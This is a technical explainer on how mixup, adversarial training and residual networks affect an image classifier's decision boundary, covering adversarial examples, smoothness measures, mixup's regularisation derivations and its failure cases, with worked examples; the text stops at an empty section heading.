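# How mixup, adversarial training and residual networks change a classifier's decision boundary

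## Decision boundaries and the different meanings of smoothness

A neural classifier is a function, learned from labelled examples, that gives an input such as an image a score for each of a fixed set of classes. It predicts the class with the highest score. These predictions divide the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each class, and the surface where two regions meet is a decision boundary. Much research on making classifiers more reliable aims to move these surfaces, flatten them or make the scores change more gradually across them.

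Mixup trains a network on weighted averages of pairs of inputs and averages their labels by the same weights. Adversarial training uses inputs that an algorithm has altered, within a small radius, to make the network's loss as large as possible. A residual connection is a path in the network's architecture that adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output. Researchers have credited all three with making a classifier "smoother", but the word has no settled meaning in this field. *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints* (2020) calls it a "broad, vague, catch all term" and lists uses that range from formal mathematical conditions to robustness against perturbed inputs. A classifier can improve on some of these properties without changing on others.

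### Scores, gaps and margins

Write f_i(x) for the raw score, or logit, that the network gives class i at the input x. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. The logit gap between two classes is

F_ij(x) = f_i(x) − f_j(x).

The function F_ij(x) is positive where class i scores higher than class j, negative where j scores higher, and zero where they tie. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) define the boundary between i and j as the set of inputs where F_ij(x) = 0. With more than two classes, this set separates two predictions only where i and j tie for the highest score. Elsewhere in the set, a third class scores higher than both.

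If every logit doubles, the gaps between logits keep their signs, so no prediction changes and no boundary moves. The probabilities do change, because softmax depends on the size of the gaps as well as their sign. Much of the confusion over smoothness arises because the probabilities can change while the boundary stays fixed.

The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest decision boundary, and the margin of a dataset is the smallest such distance among its examples. Margins are hard to compute because finding the nearest point on a deep network's decision boundary is intractable in general.

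Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation, picks the weights that give the lowest average loss on the unmodified training examples. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. This objective depends only on the network's output at the training points, so its output a short distance away from them is a by-product of the architecture and the optimiser.

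### Adversarial examples and how to find them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took correctly classified images and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label while keeping all pixel values in their legal range. They found a barely visible change for every sample they tried, and called the altered images adversarial examples. The definition has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes a small, well-crafted perturbation of a natural input that makes the model give the wrong output.

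The direction of the change matters more than its size. On the MNIST handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a small network's accuracy to zero with perturbations averaging about 0.06 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, but about half of the predictions remained correct. Szegedy and colleagues described their result as the failure of a "smoothness assumption", the assumption that close neighbours of an image should get the same label, which is a statement about margin in the vocabulary set out above.

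Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ2 norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature. An attack of radius ε may use any perturbation whose norm is at most ε, so the same radius allows different perturbations under each norm. For example, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 lets every pixel of an image change by up to 0.1. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the ℓ2 norm of such a perturbation can be as large as 0.1 × √784 = 2.8.

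*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used the same arithmetic to argue that linearity in high dimensions is enough to explain adversarial examples. If a score is a weighted sum of n features and the weights have average magnitude m, moving every feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn. The radius stays at ε while the change in the score grows with n, so in high dimensions many imperceptible changes to the features add up to a large change in the score.

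Their attack follows directly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input and takes one step of size ε in every coordinate:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

For logistic regression, the fast gradient sign perturbation is the worst possible one within the ℓ∞ radius. At ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of a logistic regression model trained to tell threes from sevens from 1.6% to 99%.

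For a deep network, FGSM is an approximation, because the gradient at the starting point may not describe the function well a full step away. Goodfellow and colleagues believed that networks were close enough to linear that this would not matter much. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested this assumption by computing exactly where a network's output changes slope along a line. Lines in the FGSM direction crossed significantly more of these changes than lines in random directions. This is evidence against using linearity to explain deep networks, although the attack works well enough.

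Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with the problem by taking many smaller steps. After each step it recomputes the gradient, and if the step has left the allowed set, it projects the result back. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at different places with very similar losses. They took this as evidence that other attacks relying on gradients alone would do little better, but acknowledged that it did not rule out an isolated point with much higher loss.

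Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and radius. The number means little without both. Paiton and colleagues tested two networks of the same design on 100 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The network with standard training classified about 95% of unaltered images correctly, 51% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 and 2% at 0.25. The adversarially trained network classified 91% of unaltered images correctly, 80% at 0.25, 36% at 1.0 and about 3% at 2.0. A weak attack overstates robust accuracy because it misses errors that a stronger one would find.

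### Properties that go by the name of smoothness

The most common meaning is that a small change to the input produces only a small change in the output. The input gradient, the vector of derivatives of a score or loss with respect to the input, measures this at a single point, and its Euclidean length is the steepest rate of change there. A Lipschitz constant covers a whole region. As *Towards Robust Neural Networks with Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) defines it, a function f has Lipschitz constant L on a set if

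‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of points in the set. Any larger number then satisfies the condition too, so the informative value is the smallest one that works. A local constant describes a neighbourhood and a global constant the entire input space. The global constant can be very large because of a steep slope somewhere that no real input ever comes near.

When the output of one function becomes the input of another, the product of their Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on the constant of the combined function. Common activation functions have a constant of 1, so, as *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) explains, one can bound a whole network by bounding each of its learnable layers. The bound is often very loose. Szegedy and colleagues calculated upper bounds of between 2.75 and 11 for the eight learnable layers of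 AlexNet, an early image classifier. The product of these bounds, leaving normalisation layers aside, is about 790,000. They noted that a large bound does not show that small adversarial perturbations exist, although a small bound rules them out.

Smoothness can also mean low curvature, where the function's gradient changes slowly. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes this change. A steep straight ramp has a large gradient and no curvature. The Hessian's norm alone is a poor measure of curvature because it shrinks whenever the whole function is scaled down. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) therefore divides the Hessian's norm by the gradient's norm plus a small constant that keeps the ratio finite. The purpose was to separate low-curvature models with steep gradients from those with shallow gradients, as the two behave very differently under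 attack.

Boundary curvature describes the surface F_ij = 0 and not the function on either side of it. At a point on the boundary, along a direction v of unit length that lies within the surface, it equals

−(vᵀ ∇²F_ij v) / ‖∇F_ij‖.

This formula also has a Hessian over a gradient, but it applies only where the gap is zero and measures only bending along the boundary. A function can curve sharply in the direction that crosses the boundary while the boundary itself is flat. In the convention of Paiton and colleagues, curvature is positive where the boundary bends towards the correctly classified input. For example, a circular boundary of radius r centred on that input has curvature 1/r.

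A surface in a space of n dimensions has n − 1 principal curvatures at each point, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions. Averaging them can mislead, because a saddle bends up one way and down the other and can have a mean curvature of zero. Paiton and colleagues found curvatures of both signs at all the boundary points they examined. Curvature is also hard to measure in the many networks that use the ReLU activation, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and its decision boundary bends only at the creases between flat pieces. Paiton and colleagues measured curvature on networks with a smoother activation.

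Boundary thickness, which Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, introduced, is about how gradually the predicted probabilities change over from one class to another. Let x_r and x_s be two inputs with predicted classes i and j, let g_ij be the probability of class i minus that of class j, and let x(t) = t·x_r + (1 − t)·x_s be the point at position t on the straight line between them. For two chosen levels α and β, the thickness is

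Θ = E[ ‖x_r − x_s‖ · ∫₀¹ 1{α < g_ij(x(t)) < β} dt ].

The indicator 1{…} is one when the probability gap lies between α and β, and zero otherwise. The integral is therefore the share of the line on which the gap is in that range, and multiplying by the line's length turns the share into a distance. E is the average over pairs of inputs. Yang and colleagues mostly set α = 0 and β = 0.75 and took x_s to be an adversarial example made from x_r. They reported that more robust networks tended to have thicker boundaries. One limitation they pointed out is that a function that zigzags several times between the two classes can have the same thickness along a line as one that makes a single steady transition.

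Some authors call a function smooth when it is made up mostly of low-frequency waves. Frequency alone does not determine how large a function's slope or second derivative is. The function 10·sin(x) oscillates slowly but has slopes of up to 10. The function 0.01·sin(50x) oscillates fifty times as fast, but its slope never exceeds 0.5. Its second derivative, however, reaches 25, compared with 10 for the slower function.

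All of these properties describe what happens when the input varies and the weights stay fixed. Other research is about whether the loss changes gently as the weights vary, with the data fixed. *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (2025) uses "smoothness" this way when it describes residual connections and normalisation layers as techniques that smooth the loss landscape and make optimisation easier. That may well be true, but it doesn't necessarily tell us anything about decision boundaries. The two kinds of gradient differ even for a linear score w·x + b, whose gradient is w with respect to the input and x with respect to the weights. In a two-layer ReLU network, doubling the first layer's weights and biases and halving the second layer's weights leaves the function from inputs to scores unchanged. Every boundary and input gradient therefore stays the same, but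 the slopes of the loss with respect to the weights change.

Margin is the distance between the decision boundary and the data, not a kind of smoothness. The logistic regression that was so vulnerable to FGSM had a flat boundary and a logit gap with no curvature, but its boundary ran too close to the digits in the ℓ∞ norm. Yang and colleagues showed that thickness equals the margin in the special case where α = 0, β = 1, x_s is the nearest boundary point to x_r, and one takes the worst case over the data instead of the average.

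### A worked example with two weights

A logistic classifier with two inputs, weights w = (3, 4) and bias b = −5 has the logit gap F(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5. The probability of the first class is σ(F) = 1/(1 + e^(−F)), and the boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5. The gradient of F is w at every point, so the Lipschitz constant of F is the length of w, √(9 + 16) = 5.

The thickness between probability gaps of 0 and 0.75 is measured from the boundary, where both classes have probability one half, to the level where the gap is 0.75. The gap is 2σ(F) − 1, so it reaches 0.75 when σ(F) = 0.875, which corresponds to odds of seven to one and F = ln 7, or about 1.95. Moving at right angles to the boundary raises F by 5 per unit of distance, so the thickness is ln 7 / 5, or about 0.39, provided that the line between the two inputs is long enough to span both levels. A line parallel to the x₁ axis crosses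 the boundary at a slant, raises F by only 3 per unit, and gives a thickness of about 0.65. Yang and colleagues preferred to measure towards adversarial examples because lines between random pairs of images inflate the result in this way.

Now double the weights and the bias. The new gap, 6x₁ + 8x₂ − 10, is zero on exactly the same line.

| Quantity | w = (3, 4), b = −5 | w = (6, 8), b = −10 |
|---|---|---|
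| Boundary | 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5 | 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5 |
| Boundary curvature | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient length of the logit gap | 5 | 10 |
| Thickness, gaps 0 to 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| ℓ2 distance from (2, 1) to the boundary | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ distance from (2, 1) to the boundary | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Probability of the predicted class at (2, 1) | 0.993 | 0.99995 |

The second classifier is twice as steep and its boundary is half as thick, but it gives every input the same label as the first. Its robust accuracy is also the same at every radius, if the attack finds the worst perturbation, because each point is the same distance from the boundary. Standard training still favours the second classifier on correctly classified examples because their cross-entropy loss is lower. At (2, 1), the loss falls from 0.0067 to 0.00005.

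Whether the second classifier is "twice as steep" depends on which output one differentiates. If one differentiates the probability instead of the logit gap, the gradient still doubles on the boundary, from 1.25 to 2.5, but at (2, 1) it drops from about 0.033 to 0.0005 because the sigmoid has levelled off there. Measuring probability gradients only at confidently classified points would therefore make the second classifier look smoother.

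A classifier's output can also change slowly across a sharply curved boundary. Consider the logit gap F(x) = 0.1 · (x₂ − 0.1·sin(20x₁)). Its gradient is never longer than about 0.22, less than a twentieth of that in the first linear classifier, and a point moving straight up from the crest of a ripple in the boundary travels more than 19 units before the probability gap reaches 0.75. The classifier is very smooth as measured by gradient and thickness, but its boundary ripples tightly, with a curvature of up to 40, equivalent to that of a circle of radius 0.025.

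The claim that a classifier is smoother therefore needs different evidence from the claim that its decision boundary is smoother. Smaller input gradients or a thicker boundary support the first claim, though a network can achieve both just by becoming less confident. The second claim requires measuring, at points where the logit gap is zero, a quantity such as boundary curvature that does not change when all the logits are multiplied by a constant.

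## How mixup penalises steep and curved functions

Mixup places artificial training points in the gaps between the real ones, where standard training leaves the network's output uncontrolled. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed it as a replacement for the ordinary training step:

1. Draw a weight λ between 0 and 1 from the Beta(α, α) distribution.
2. Pick two training examples at random, (x_i, y_i) and (x_j, y_j). Each label is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class.
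3. Average the inputs and the labels by the same weights: x̃ = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j and ỹ = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j.
4. Adjust the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss on (x̃, ỹ).

Mixing an image of a cat with one of a dog at λ = 0.7 gives a cat with a faint dog over it, labelled 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. The setting α controls how evenly the two images tend to be mixed. Small values put most draws of λ near 0 or 1, so one image dominates, and mixup approaches standard training as α approaches zero. At α = 1 every λ is equally likely, and large values concentrate λ near one half. Mixup adds almost no computation, because the code mixes each batch with a shuffled copy of itself.

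A network that fits these labels perfectly gives class probabilities that change linearly along the line between two examples. Its logit gap equals ln(λ/(1 − λ)), which is nearly linear in the middle but gets steeper without limit near the two examples. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, still classes mixup as a heuristic and proposes looking for logits that vary roughly linearly with λ. By this formula, they can do so only away from the two examples.

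### The first experiments

ImageNet has 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. After 200 passes through them, ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, had an error rate of 22.1% with mixup at α = 0.2 and 23.6% without it. After 90 passes, mixup lowered the error rate by only 0.2 percentage points. Values of α between 0.1 and 0.4 helped, and larger values led to underfitting.

On CIFAR-10, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues used mixup with α = 1, which lowered the error rates of three architectures from 5.6% to 4.2%, from 3.8% to 2.7% and from 3.7% to 2.7%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the error of the smallest of the three fell from 25.6% to 21.1%. Mixup also lowered the error on five of six small tabular datasets and left the sixth unchanged. On a set of spoken commands, the error of the VGG-11 network fell from 4.6% to 3.4%, but that of the smaller LeNet rose from 10.3% to 11.3%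 at α = 0.2. This fits the pattern on ImageNet, where larger networks and longer training runs gained the most.

The label-noise test shows most clearly that mixup changes what a network can memorise. The researchers replaced 20%, 50% or 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones, left the test labels unchanged, and trained networks for 200 passes over the training data.

| Labels replaced | Final test error, standard | Final test error, mixup | Training error on replaced labels, standard | Training error on replaced labels, mixup |
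|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.6% | 6.4% | 0.3% | 86.3% |
| 50% | 44.6% | 12.7% | 0.6% | 85.7% |
| 80% | 73.9% | 30.9% | 0.8% | 85.4% |

The standard network learned almost every false label, while the mixup network learned few. The comparison somewhat favours mixup. Its figures come from the best of four values of α, and stopping the standard network when its test error was lowest would have cut that error to 12.7%, 18.8% and 36.5%. Mixup's lowest errors were still much lower, at 5.9%, 11.3% and 25.3%.

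Further tests on CIFAR-10 measured the effect of separate parts of mixup. With weight decay at the value that suited mixup, the standard network's error was 5.53% and mixup's was 4.24%. Mixing the inputs but keeping the label of the nearer example gave 5.17%, and mixing only within a class gave 5.23%. Softening the labels without changing the inputs gave 5.25% at best. Adding random noise to the inputs did not help at this setting, and strong noise raised the error to 7.16%. Most of the benefit therefore depends on mixing examples from different classes and mixing their labels in the same proportion as the inputs.

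Zhang, Cisse and colleagues also tested two CIFAR-10 networks at points between training images. The mixup network less often predicted a class that matched neither image, and its input gradients were smaller. For a separate two-class toy problem, they wrote that mixup leads to decision boundaries that "transition linearly from class to class". The phrase refers to how the probabilities change across a boundary, not to whether the boundary itself is flat.

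### Mixup as a move towards another example

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, rewrote mixup as standard training plus explicit penalties. Their derivation covers any loss of the form

ℓ(x, y) = h(f(x)) − y·f(x).

If the two classes are labelled 0 and 1, and f is the logit for class 1 minus the logit for class 0, then choosing h(f) = ln(1 + e^f) gives the cross-entropy loss.

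The derivation begins with the mixed label. The loss is linear in y, so one can split it:

ℓ(x̃, λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j) = λ·ℓ(x̃, y_i) + (1 − λ)·ℓ(x̃, y_j).

On average, training on the soft label is the same as giving x̃ the hard label y_i with probability λ and y_j otherwise.

Now consider only the cases where the coin picks y_i. They are more common when λ is large, so within them λ follows Beta(α + 1, α) instead of Beta(α, α). The cases where the coin picks y_j are mirror images, and swapping the names of the two examples turns them into the same thing. The mixup loss therefore equals

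L_mix = (1/n) Σᵢ E[ ℓ(x_i + (1 − λ)(r − x_i), y_i) ],

where r is a training input drawn at random and λ follows Beta(α + 1, α). Up to this point nothing is approximate. Each example keeps its own hard label while its input moves a fraction 1 − λ of the way towards another training input, whose label has dropped out of the formula.

The approximation comes in the last step, a second-order Taylor expansion in the size of the move. Let p_i be the probability that the network gives class 1 at x_i. For the cross-entropy loss, the first derivative of h at f(x_i) is p_i and the second is p_i(1 − p_i). Applying the chain rule and averaging over λ and r gives

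L_mix ≈ L_standard + R1 + R2 + R3,

with

R1 = E[1 − λ] · (1/n) Σᵢ (p_i − y_i) ∇f(x_i)·(x̄ − x_i),

R2 = ½E[(1 − λ)²] · (1/n) Σᵢ p_i(1 − p_i) E_r[(∇f(x_i)·(r − x_i))²],

R3 = ½E[(1 − λ)²] · (1/n) Σᵢ (p_i − y_i) E_r[(r − x_i)ᵀ ∇²f(x_i) (r − x_i)],

where x̄ is the mean training input. R1 and R2 act on the input gradient of the logit gap, and R3 acts on its Hessian.

### What the three terms penalise

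R2 is the plainest of the three. It is never negative, and it grows with the square of the slope between an example and the other training inputs. Averaging over r turns the squared slope into

∇f(x_i)ᵀ Σ ∇f(x_i) + (∇f(x_i)·(x̄ − x_i))²,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs. The penalty is therefore heavy in directions where the data vary a great deal and light where they vary little. A pixel with the same value in every training image adds nothing to r − x_i, so R2 leaves the slope along that pixel free. An attacker has no such restriction, and can change any pixel within the radius.

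R1 can be positive or negative. If a correctly classified example's score weakens as the input moves toward the mean input, R1 is positive and grows with the slope in that direction.

The sign of R3 depends on the label, so R3 does not penalise all curvature. For an example of class 1, p_i − y_i is negative, so R3 is lower when f bends upwards between x_i and the other inputs; for class 0, it is lower when f bends downwards. In both cases, R3 is lower when the score for the correct class stays higher than a straight line would predict as the input moves away from x_i. In a ReLU network, the Hessian is zero almost everywhere, so R3 vanishes and the expansion misses the creases where the network bends. The pressure towards straightness comes from the exact loss, which compares the network's output with labels that change linearly along the whole line between two inputs.

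The parameter α determines the weights. If λ follows Beta(α + 1, α), then E[1 − λ] is α/(2α + 1) and E[(1 − λ)²] is half that.

| α | E[1 − λ] | E[(1 − λ)²] |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.143 | 0.071 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| Limit for large α | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The expansion is accurate for short distances, but at α = 1 the average example moves a long way, a third of the distance to another training image. Zhang, Deng and colleagues compared the exact and approximate losses during training on a two-dimensional toy dataset of two interleaved half-moons, and found them close for both logistic regression and a small ReLU network. This is weak evidence that the approximation is also close for image networks.

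### A second derivation, and a model that mixup leaves alone

Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, worked independently and arrived at a different decomposition. They treated the example with the larger weight as the main one in each pair, so that its weight lies between one half and 1. Let m be the mean of that weight. The average position of a mixed example is then

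x̃_i = x̄ + m(x_i − x̄), ỹ_i = ȳ + m(y_i − ȳ),

and mixup is the same as training on these shrunken inputs and labels with random noise added to both. The noise has a mean of zero, and the noise in the input is correlated with the noise in the label. This rewriting is also exact. At α = 1, m is 0.75, so with two balanced classes the labels 0 and 1 become 0.125 and 0.875. At α = 0.2, m is about 0.90.

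A mixup network learns a function of inputs shrunk towards the mean, but users normally give it raw inputs. Carratino and colleagues corrected for this at test time by shrinking the inputs in the same way and stretching the outputs back. On ImageNet with α = 0.5, the correction raised accuracy from 77.66% to 77.80% and reduced the calibration error, the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, from 0.071 to 0.028. On artificially corrupted images, it did more harm than good.

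Their Taylor expansion, taken around the shrunken examples, also has a gradient term and a Hessian term. The gradient term penalises the difference between the network's gradient and a target slope, rather than pulling the slope towards zero. Under squared error, the target is the slope of a linear model fitted to the same data, so the term does not penalise steepness that a good linear model would share. This target comes from the correlation between the noise in the inputs and the noise in the labels, which may explain why mixing the inputs alone worked less well in the 2017 tests.

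Under cross-entropy, the slope penalties in both derivations include the factor p(1 − p), which shrinks to zero as the network becomes certain. Carratino and colleagues argued that the softened labels keep the penalty active even on easy examples, because they stop the predictions from reaching 0 or 1.

They also trained a LeNet on CIFAR-10 with the approximate loss, and it closely matched one trained with ordinary mixup in both training and test performance. They had left out the Hessian term because it made training unstable. The softened labels and the slope penalty were therefore enough to reproduce mixup's behaviour in this network, so the experiment gives no support to the idea that mixup works by directly penalising the Hessian.

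Linear least squares is a useful check on any claim that mixup always flattens a function. Let e_i be the difference between the label and the prediction at example i. For a linear model, the error at a mixed point is the same mixture of the two errors, λe_i + (1 − λ)e_j. Squaring this and averaging over all pairs gives

L_mix = (1 − 2c) · mean(e²) + 2c · (mean e)², with c = E[λ(1 − λ)].

The ordinary least-squares solution minimises the mean squared error and, if the model has an intercept, also makes the mean error zero. It therefore minimises both parts at once, so mixup does not change the fitted model. Carratino and colleagues proved this in 2020, and Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues derived it again in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) as part of a wider comparison of robust training methods. Adding Gaussian noise to the model's inputs does change the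 solution, because it is equivalent to penalising the squared length of the weights.

R1 and R2 are not zero in this case. For inputs with a mean of zero, they sum to −E[1 − λ] times the part of the standard loss that depends on the slopes. Together they change the scale of that part without moving its minimum, so reading one penalty by itself can be misleading.

The result does not always hold for other losses or models. Hanselle and colleagues proved that mixup changes the solution of a linear model with the logistic loss on some datasets, and changes a squared-error fit of the form b + wx² on others.

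### A worked example with two training points

Suppose a classifier has two training inputs, −1 with label 0 and +1 with label 1, and its logit gap is f(x) = θx. For every positive θ, the boundary is at x = 0, a distance of 1 from both examples.

The standard loss, ln(1 + e^(−θ)), keeps falling as θ grows, so standard training drives θ towards infinity and the predicted probability towards a step function at zero.

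With mixup at α = 1, half of the random pairs match a point with itself and contribute the standard loss. The other half produce an input t, spread evenly between −1 and +1, with the label (1 + t)/2. The exact mixup loss is

L(θ) = ½ ln(1 + e^(−θ)) + ½ ( E_t[ln(1 + e^(θt))] − θ/6 ).

A very steep sigmoid fits the two original points well but fits the linearly interpolated labels between them badly, so for large θ the loss grows roughly as θ/24. The numerical minimum is at θ ≈ 3.54, where the network assigns 97% probability to the correct class at each training point. At α = 0.2, most mixtures stay close to one of the original points, and the optimal θ rises to about 4.2.

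The expansion of Zhang, Deng and colleagues gives, for α = 1,

L(θ) ≈ ln(1 + e^(−θ)) + ⅓·θσ(−θ) + ⅙·θ²σ(θ)σ(−θ),

where σ is the sigmoid function. All three terms approach zero as θ grows, so this version has no finite optimum. Expanding around the shrunken inputs with softened labels, as Carratino and colleagues did, gives a minimum at about θ = 4.0.

| θ | Standard loss | Exact mixup loss | Zhang, Deng and colleagues' expansion | Carratino and colleagues' expansion |
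|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.440 | 0.436 | 0.440 |
| 3.54 | 0.029 | 0.274 | 0.119 | 0.255 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.458 | 0.001 | 0.420 |

At θ = 1, both expansions are accurate. At θ = 10, the one with R1 and R2 is wrong by a factor of almost 500. R1 is proportional to the prediction error and R2 to p(1 − p), and both quantities are close to zero at training points that the network fits confidently. The exact loss is high halfway between the points, where the function changes steeply, but that is too far away to affect the derivatives at the training points. Networks that reach zero training error are often this confident, so R1, R2 and R3 are a poor guide to what mixup does late in training.

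Mixup makes the classifier less steep and the boundary thicker (ln 7 / 3.54, or 0.55, between probability gaps of 0 and 0.75), but the boundary stays at zero throughout, so neither the predictions nor the two margins change. This result depends on the symmetry of the example. Carratino and colleagues illustrated a toy problem in which the best possible classifier for the mixed data has a different boundary from the best one for the original data.

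### The bound on adversarial loss

The adversarial loss at radius η is the average, over the training examples, of the highest loss that a perturbation of ℓ2 norm at most η can cause. When f is linear near an example, a second-order expansion of its adversarial loss is

ℓ(x_i, y_i) + η·|p_i − y_i|·‖∇f(x_i)‖ + ½η²·p_i(1 − p_i)·‖∇f(x_i)‖².

The term in η has the same ingredients as R1, and the term in η² has those of R2. Zhang, Deng and colleagues used this to prove that the approximate mixup loss is at least as large as the approximate adversarial loss, if each example has its own radius

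η_i = E[1 − λ] · |cos(∇f(x_i), x_i)| · c√d,

where d is the number of input features and no training input is shorter than c√d. A low mixup loss then implies a low adversarial loss at these radii, as far as the two approximations hold. The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The loss is logistic, with labels 0 and 1.
- At every training point, f(x_i) = ∇f(x_i)·x_i and the Hessian is zero. ReLU networks without bias terms satisfy this almost everywhere.
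- The network classifies every training example correctly.
- The training inputs have a mean of zero. The proof uses this condition, although the theorem as stated omits it.

The radius depends on the data and on the trained weights, so two networks with the same mixup loss can have different guarantees. Under the second assumption, the cosine multiplied by the length of x_i equals |f(x_i)|/‖∇f(x_i)‖, which for a linear classifier is the distance from x_i to the boundary. The guaranteed radius is at most 14% of this distance at α = 0.2 and a third of it at α = 1, so a perturbation of that size could not have changed a linear classifier's prediction anyway. The theorem limits how much the loss can rise inside the margin that an example already has, but it is no reason to expect a wider margin. In the two-point example, the radius at α = 1 is 1/3 for every positive θ, and the margin is always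 1.

A single radius that holds for all examples must use the smallest cosine in the training set. Zhang, Deng and colleagues tracked this minimum in a small ReLU network trained on 100 random points in ten dimensions. It rose from 0.00002 before training to 0.061 afterwards, although the cosine exceeded 0.8 for several points. At α = 1, a cosine of 0.061 gives a radius of about 2% of the length of the shortest training input.

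Zhang, Deng and colleagues claimed only that mixup helps against small attacks, which tend to be single-step ones, and the original mixup experiments are consistent with this. On ImageNet, FGSM computed on the network under attack raised the error of a standard ResNet-101 to 90.7% and that of a mixup-trained one to 75.2%, but a ten-step version raised both above 99%. When the adversarial images came from a different, standard network, mixup reduced the error from 57.0% to 46.0% for the one-step attack and from 57.3% to 40.9% for the ten-step attack. These attacks are easier to resist because they follow the other network's gradients and may miss the directions in which the mixup network is weakest.

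## When mixup helps and when it fails

Mixup labels every blend of two training inputs by a fixed rule, regardless of what the blend looks like. If a blend matches or nearly matches a real example of another class, the loss pulls the network towards two different predictions for almost the same input. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2019), in *Mixup as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, called this manifold intrusion. Two different pairs of examples can also produce nearly the same blend with different labels. The harm from these conflicts depends on how the data are arranged, on the mixing parameter α and on how sharply the network's output can change.

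### A dataset on which mixup fails

*Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-Style Training* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives a very small example of the problem, with three training points on a line. The points at 0 and 2 belong to class A, and the point at 1 belongs to class B. Averaging the two class A points gives a mixed point at 1 that is labeled purely A, which conflicts with the class B training point there.

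When α is large, nearly every mixing weight is close to one half. Two of the nine equally likely ordered pairs (0 with 2, and 2 with 0) then land close to 1 with the label A, and one (1 with itself) lands there with the label B. A network that cannot separate these cases minimises its loss by giving class A a probability of 2/3 at the middle point, so it misclassifies that point.

Chidambaram and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 512 hidden units on this dataset. Its predictions at the middle point moved towards 2/3 as α grew.

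| α | Probability of class A at 0 | At 1 (true class B) | At 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.156 | 0.979 |
| 32 | 1.000 | 0.603 | 0.997 |
| 128 | 1.000 | 0.650 | 0.997 |

At α = 1, the blends of 0 and 2 spread evenly between those points, so few fall near the middle point and the network classifies it correctly. Mixup still fails at α = 1 on some similar datasets.

A discontinuous function can still fit the middle point. Pairing that point with itself puts a training example at exactly 1, whereas a blend of 0 and 2 has zero probability of landing there. The best unrestricted function therefore has an isolated spike at the middle point, and Chidambaram and colleagues proved that such a function classifies every training example correctly on any finite dataset. Neural networks are continuous, so they can only approximate the spike with a steep slope. If a conflicting blend lies at a distance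 ε from a real example, fitting both requires the predicted probability to change by nearly 1 over that distance, which takes a Lipschitz constant of about 1/ε. Label conflict is therefore a bigger problem for smoother networks.

### When the training examples are safe

Mixup cannot cause this failure if no training example lies on a line segment between an example of a different class and any other example. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that, under this condition, the optimal mixup classifier assigns probability 1 to each training example's correct class and is continuous at those points.

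Checking the condition exactly on an image dataset takes too much computation, so they estimated how close it comes to failing. They took a fifth of each dataset, generated one pass's worth of blends at α = 1024, and measured the distance from each blend to the nearest example of a class not used in it. The smallest Euclidean distances to training images were 11.4 on MNIST, 17.7 on CIFAR-10 and 12.9 on CIFAR-100. Deep networks have large Lipschitz constants, so these distances are easily large enough for a network to fit both the blend and the real image. The check could still miss conflicts, because the full datasets contain more images and therefore closer pairs, and because it doesn't count blends of a cat and a dog that are close to another real cat.

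A direct test led to the same conclusion. ResNet-18 networks were trained for 50 passes with α = 1024, and their accuracy on the original training images was within 1% of that of standard training for all three datasets. Chidambaram and colleagues argued that this challenges Guo and colleagues' suggestion that label conflict makes large values of α harmful on these benchmarks. The result is good evidence that label conflict does not stop the networks from fitting the training set, but it does not show that they generalise as well as networks trained the standard way.

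The result is surprising because this training uses almost nothing but midpoints. On average, only one example per pass is paired with itself. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that the midpoints of six or more randomly drawn points almost always determine the points themselves, so the midpoints still contain the information about the originals. They did not explain why gradient descent recovers that information so quickly.

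### Margins and the number of examples needed

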